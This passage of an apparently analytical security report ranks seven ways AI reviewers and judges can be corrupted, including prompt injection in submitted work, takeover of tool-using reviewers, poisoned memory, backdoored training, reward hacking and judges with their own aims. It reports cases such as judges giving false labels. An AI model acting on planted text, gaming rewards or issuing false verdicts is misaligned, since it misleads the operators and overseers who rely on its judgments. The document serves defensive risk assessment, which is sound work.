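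score = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and persistent memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1.00 if attackers have used the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. M falls from 1.00 to 0.67 as protections get stronger.

For a flaw that lets an outsider plant a false note in the reviewer's memory, we can use the B of 5.8 from OWASP's own example of poisoned memory. If the reviewer gets 1 each for autonomy, control by natural language and lasting memory, and 0.5 each for tools, use of context, unpredictability, opacity and contact with other agents, F is 5.5. With a known exploit and no protections, the score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 8.0, which is "High".

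If a person has to approve every merge, autonomy drops to 0, F to 4.5 and the score to 7.6, which is still "High". OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so by this measure human approval makes no difference. An assessor could also count the person as a partial protection, with M at 0.83, which lowers the score to 6.3, or "Medium". Two careful assessors could differ on whether to do this and so reach different ratings.

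The system is a poor guide to likelihood, particularly for severe flaws. OWASP's supply-chain example has a B of 9.3 and an F of 6.5. Its final score is 9.8 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and 9.5 if nobody has shown that it can work, and both scores are rated "Critical". OWASP justifies scoring a known exploit only slightly below real attacks by arguing that attackers can quickly turn a published example into a working attack. This argument is reasonable for prompt injection, which needs only text, but less so for poisoning a model's training.

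Experts also disagree with the order of OWASP's list, which presents its ten core risks in descending order of expert-assessed severity and puts goal manipulation last. The same document reports that contributors surveyed in December 2025 rated goal manipulation near the top, behind access-control failures and unsafe links to critical systems. The average ratings for all ten risks covered only 31% of the available range, so the experts saw no large differences between them.

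AIVSS does not treat rogue agents as a separate vulnerability either. OWASP regards them as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement. That explanation fits an agent that exceeds its permissions, but it fits a misaligned judge less well, because the judge can give a false verdict even with correct permissions and a complete log.

### The criteria

None of these schemes can rank all seven routes, but together they suggest what to compare. The access an attacker needs affects how often people try a route and how often their attempts reach the reviewer. Tests on current models indicate how often the attempts that reach it succeed, and ease of detection affects whether a later check stops them. The strength of the evidence is separate from these factors and determines how much confidence to place in the assessment of each. Real abuse is the strongest evidence,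 followed by a researcher's demonstration on a live product and then a laboratory result.

| Route | Access needed | Strongest evidence | Results on recent models | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the work | Permission to submit work | Real attempts, and proof on GitHub Copilot | Strong reviewers mostly resist, weaker ones often approve | Moderate, since the text stays on record |
| Takeover of a reviewer with tools | Permission to submit text, and a careless set-up | Real abuse of Cline's issue-sorting agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both attempts at ambient-code | Fairly easy if someone reads the log of actions |
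| Poisoned tools, documents or memory | Control of a source the reviewer consults | Real attempts on assistants, laboratory tests on other agents | Tool poisoning worked 0.4% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% on Amazon Nova Pro | Hard, since the submission is clean |
| Compromised supplier or forged verdict | A supplier's systems or an approver's credentials | Real abuse at Trivy and LiteLLM | The model's resistance hardly matters | Fairly easy for altered software, hard for an altered hosted model |
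| Backdoored training | Training data or model weights | Laboratory only | Up to 95% success, but on small judges | Very hard without the trigger |
| Reward hacking | None | Research training runs | An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats | Moderate, using work of known quality |
| Aims of its own | None | Laboratory only | Claude judges gave up to 85.6% false labels in one scenario | Hard, since the errors look ordinary |

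The percentages are not comparable because each study defined success differently and chose its own cases. The remaining criterion, severity, depends on how many verdicts a route can corrupt, how long the corruption lasts and what else the attacker gains.

### Likelihood as a product

A route causes a harmful approval only if four things happen in turn. Its likelihood is therefore

L = a × r × c × e

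Here a is the chance that someone attempts the route, r is the chance that the attempt reaches the reviewer, c is the chance that it turns the reviewer's rejection into an approval, and e is the chance that this approval then gets past every later check. For routes with no attacker, a is the chance that the fault arises in training, and r is the chance that the reviewer meets a case that triggers it.

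The table shows this calculation for two routes over one year on a public project where a second AI reviewer checks each approval. All figures are illustrative.

| Factor | Misleading description | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts it (a) | 20% | 1% |
| It reaches the reviewer (r) | 100% | 5% |
| It turns a rejection into an approval (c) | 20% | 80% |
| The second reviewer also approves (e) | 20% | 10% |
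| Likelihood (L) | 0.8% | 0.004% |

The reviewer reads every description, so r is 100% for that route. The second reviewer also reads the description, so it is wrong more often there than in the backdoor column, where it is a clean model that sometimes misses a flaw. Once in place, the backdoor is four times as effective as the description, but overall it is 200 times less likely to cause a harmful approval. A high success rate in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a route should rank highly.

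Multiplying the probabilities of a pathway's steps gives its exact likelihood if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People usually estimate the probabilities separately, and the product is then right only if the steps are independent. Shared causes often make the true likelihood higher than the product.

In the first column, the 20% for the second reviewer is its average rate of error on such changes. But a change that fooled the first reviewer is probably harder or more persuasive than average. If each reviewer wrongly approves a share p of these changes, and their errors have a correlation ρ, both approve with probability

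p² + ρp(1 − p)

Kohli found a correlation of 0.391 between AI judges, which can serve as a rough guide. With p at 20%, that correlation raises the chance that both reviewers approve from 4% to 10.3%. The second reviewer then approves 51% of the changes that fooled the first, and L rises from 0.8% to 2.1%.

Sharing a model matters even more for the backdoor. If both reviewers use the poisoned model, the trigger works on both, and e might be 90% instead of 10%. L then rises ninefold, to 0.036%. The misleading description is still the more likely route, but by a factor of 57 instead of 200.

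Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose half of all projects have a weak reviewer that a description fools 35% of the time, and the other half have a strong one that it fools 5% of the time. The average is 20%, but if attackers make three-quarters of their attempts on the weak projects, 27.5% of attempts succeed. An operator with a strong reviewer would overestimate its risk by using the average. An operator with a weak one would underestimate its risk, both because attempts on it succeed more often than average and because it attracts more of them.

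### The ranking

The ranking below covers the public pipeline over one year. It includes any harmful false verdict and any harmful action by the evaluator or in its name, such as leaking a key. The ranking is a judgment based on the criteria, because nobody has measured all four factors for any of the seven routes. High confidence means that new evidence that is likely to appear would move a route by at most one place, moderate means about two, and low means more.

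| Route | Likelihood (1 = most likely) | Confidence | Severity (1 = worst) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the work | 1 | High | 6 | Moderate |
| Compromised supplier or forged verdict | 2 | Moderate | 1 | High |
| Takeover of a reviewer with tools | 3 | Moderate | 3 | Moderate |
| Reward hacking | 4 | Low | 7 | Low |
| Poisoned tools, documents or memory | 5 | Low | 5 | Moderate |
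| Aims of its own | 6 | Low | 4 | Low |
| Backdoored training | 7 | Moderate | 2 | Low |

Misleading text ranks first for likelihood because anyone can try it, the reviewer has to read it, and the attacker can revise it after a failure. The strongest models resist it well, but many projects use cheaper ones. Misleading text ranks low for severity because each attempt usually affects one code change, although one security hole in a popular library could still do great damage.

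Supplier compromise ranks second, just ahead of takeover, because attackers have used it repeatedly and a better model does not stop it. Takeover ranks higher for a project that lets any stranger start a reviewer with write access. Supplier compromise could also do the most damage, since one breach can let attackers steal credentials from thousands of customers as well as alter their verdicts. A takeover normally affects one project, but at Cline it opened a path to the software's users.

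Reward hacking is hard to rank. It needs no attacker and has appeared in many training runs, so some reviewers have probably learned to approve work that merely looks good. Most of the resulting errors are likely to be minor, and operators can't easily tell them from ordinary mistakes. Poisoned sources rank just below it because the attacker has to plant something and then wait for the reviewer to use it, but a planted rule can affect many reviews before anyone deletes it.

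Few code changes raise the moral issues that led Claude judges to give false labels, so r is small for learned aims and they rank sixth. A backdoor is the least likely pathway because of the access and patience it requires. If one got into a widely used model, though, every reviewer built on that model would share it, and it could go unnoticed for months, whereas the Trivy and LiteLLM breaches came to light within hours or days.

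Adding or multiplying the ranks in the two columns would be misleading because they show only order. The gap between first and second may be much larger or smaller than the gap between fifth and sixth. OWASP warns against averaging its scores for a similar reason. It is safer to start with the routes that rank high in either column, here misleading text and supplier compromise, and then consider a cheap precaution against a backdoor, such as a second reviewer with a different base model.

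### A private pipeline

If a company instead reviewed only code from its own staff and coding agent, and its agents read nothing from the web, misleading text and takeovers would fall to the middle of the likelihood ranking. Only an employee or a misbehaving coding agent could attempt them. An insider who knows the reviewer well may be more likely to succeed on each attempt, but there are far fewer insiders than strangers.

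At a company that blocks text from strangers, the supplier route would rank first, because the company still installs software updates and usually rents its model. Reward hacking would come second, because the coding agent's training may have taught it to satisfy reviewers, and a firewall can't change that. Poisoned documents would remain possible wherever many employees can add to a shared store.

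Severity would change less. A takeover might even be worse than on a public project, because a private reviewer may have access to confidential code and customer data.

### A judge used in training

When the judge's scores train another model, reward hacking becomes the most likely route, and this is probably the firmest placing in the whole analysis. The generator produces a huge number of answers, and training strengthens whatever scores well. If one answer in 1,000 fools the judge, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 does so is

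1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

or more than 99.99%. The first two factors in the product are then close to 1, with nobody trying to attack.

A judge's own aims would also move up, perhaps to second. A code reviewer's verdict rarely affects another model's values, but a judge used in training may see many cases where it does, as the Claude judges did in the tests by Lynch and colleagues. Backdoors would move up by less. An attacker still needs access to the judge's training, but gains more from it because the effect can carry over to every model the judge trains.

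Severity changes the most between code review and training. A false verdict in code review affects one change, which somebody can later undo, whereas false verdicts in training alter the weights of a model that may go on to judge or train others. A judge with aims of its own would then be the most severe of the seven pathways, because it could consistently favour the same values and its errors would not average out. Reward hacking would rise from last place for severity to near the top. Misleading text from strangers would matter little unless their writing was among the work being scored.

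### Incidents that nobody notices or reports

One could object that this ranking reflects publicity rather than risk. Supplier breaches and takeovers rank high partly because they have been documented, but they also leave the clearest traces, since stolen credentials and unauthorised releases lead to investigations. When a planted note causes a reviewer to wrongly approve a few changes, the approvals look like ordinary mistakes.

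The effect could be large. If people notice and publish a share d of the incidents on some route, the chance of seeing no reports after n incidents is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 50%, four incidents would leave about a 6% chance of no reports. If d is 1%, it would take almost 300 incidents to bring that chance down to 5%. These values of d are illustrative, but they show why the absence of any known backdoored evaluator is weak evidence. Thousands of incidents would be surprising, but dozens could easily have gone unnoticed.

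Published cases are also a biased sample of what people do find. Attacks on public GitHub projects leave public logs, but a company can keep an attack on its private pipeline secret. Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work than ones that fail, and security companies have products to sell. Lists of incidents can mix these sources. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present their ten risks as lived experience, but two of their examples, EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP exploit, were demonstrations by researchers.

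Academic reviews are also selective. Al Masoud and colleagues searched for "LLM-as-a-Judge" together with terms such as "security" and "reliability", and favoured leading journals and conferences. Such a search could easily miss work on code reviewers, reward models or verifiers, which often uses different terms for the same problem.

The objection rules out ranking by the number of incidents, and it is the main reason confidence is low in several places. It has less effect on the top and bottom of the likelihood ranking, which depend mostly on access. Misleading text would be easy to try even if nobody had reported a case, and poisoning a model's training would still take far more effort. The objection affects the middle of the ranking more. If hidden cases turned out to be common, poisoned sources and learned aims would be the most likely to move up, because both produce errors that look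 ordinary.

A project could provide better data by publishing how many changes its reviewer judged, how many contained apparent manipulation, and how many deliberately planted flaws the reviewer missed. Dividing the second figure by the first would help to estimate how often people attempt the visible routes. The third would measure the reviewer's errors without waiting for an attack to be discovered. These figures would still miss manipulation that nobody recognises, and a backdoor whose trigger never appears among the planted flaws.
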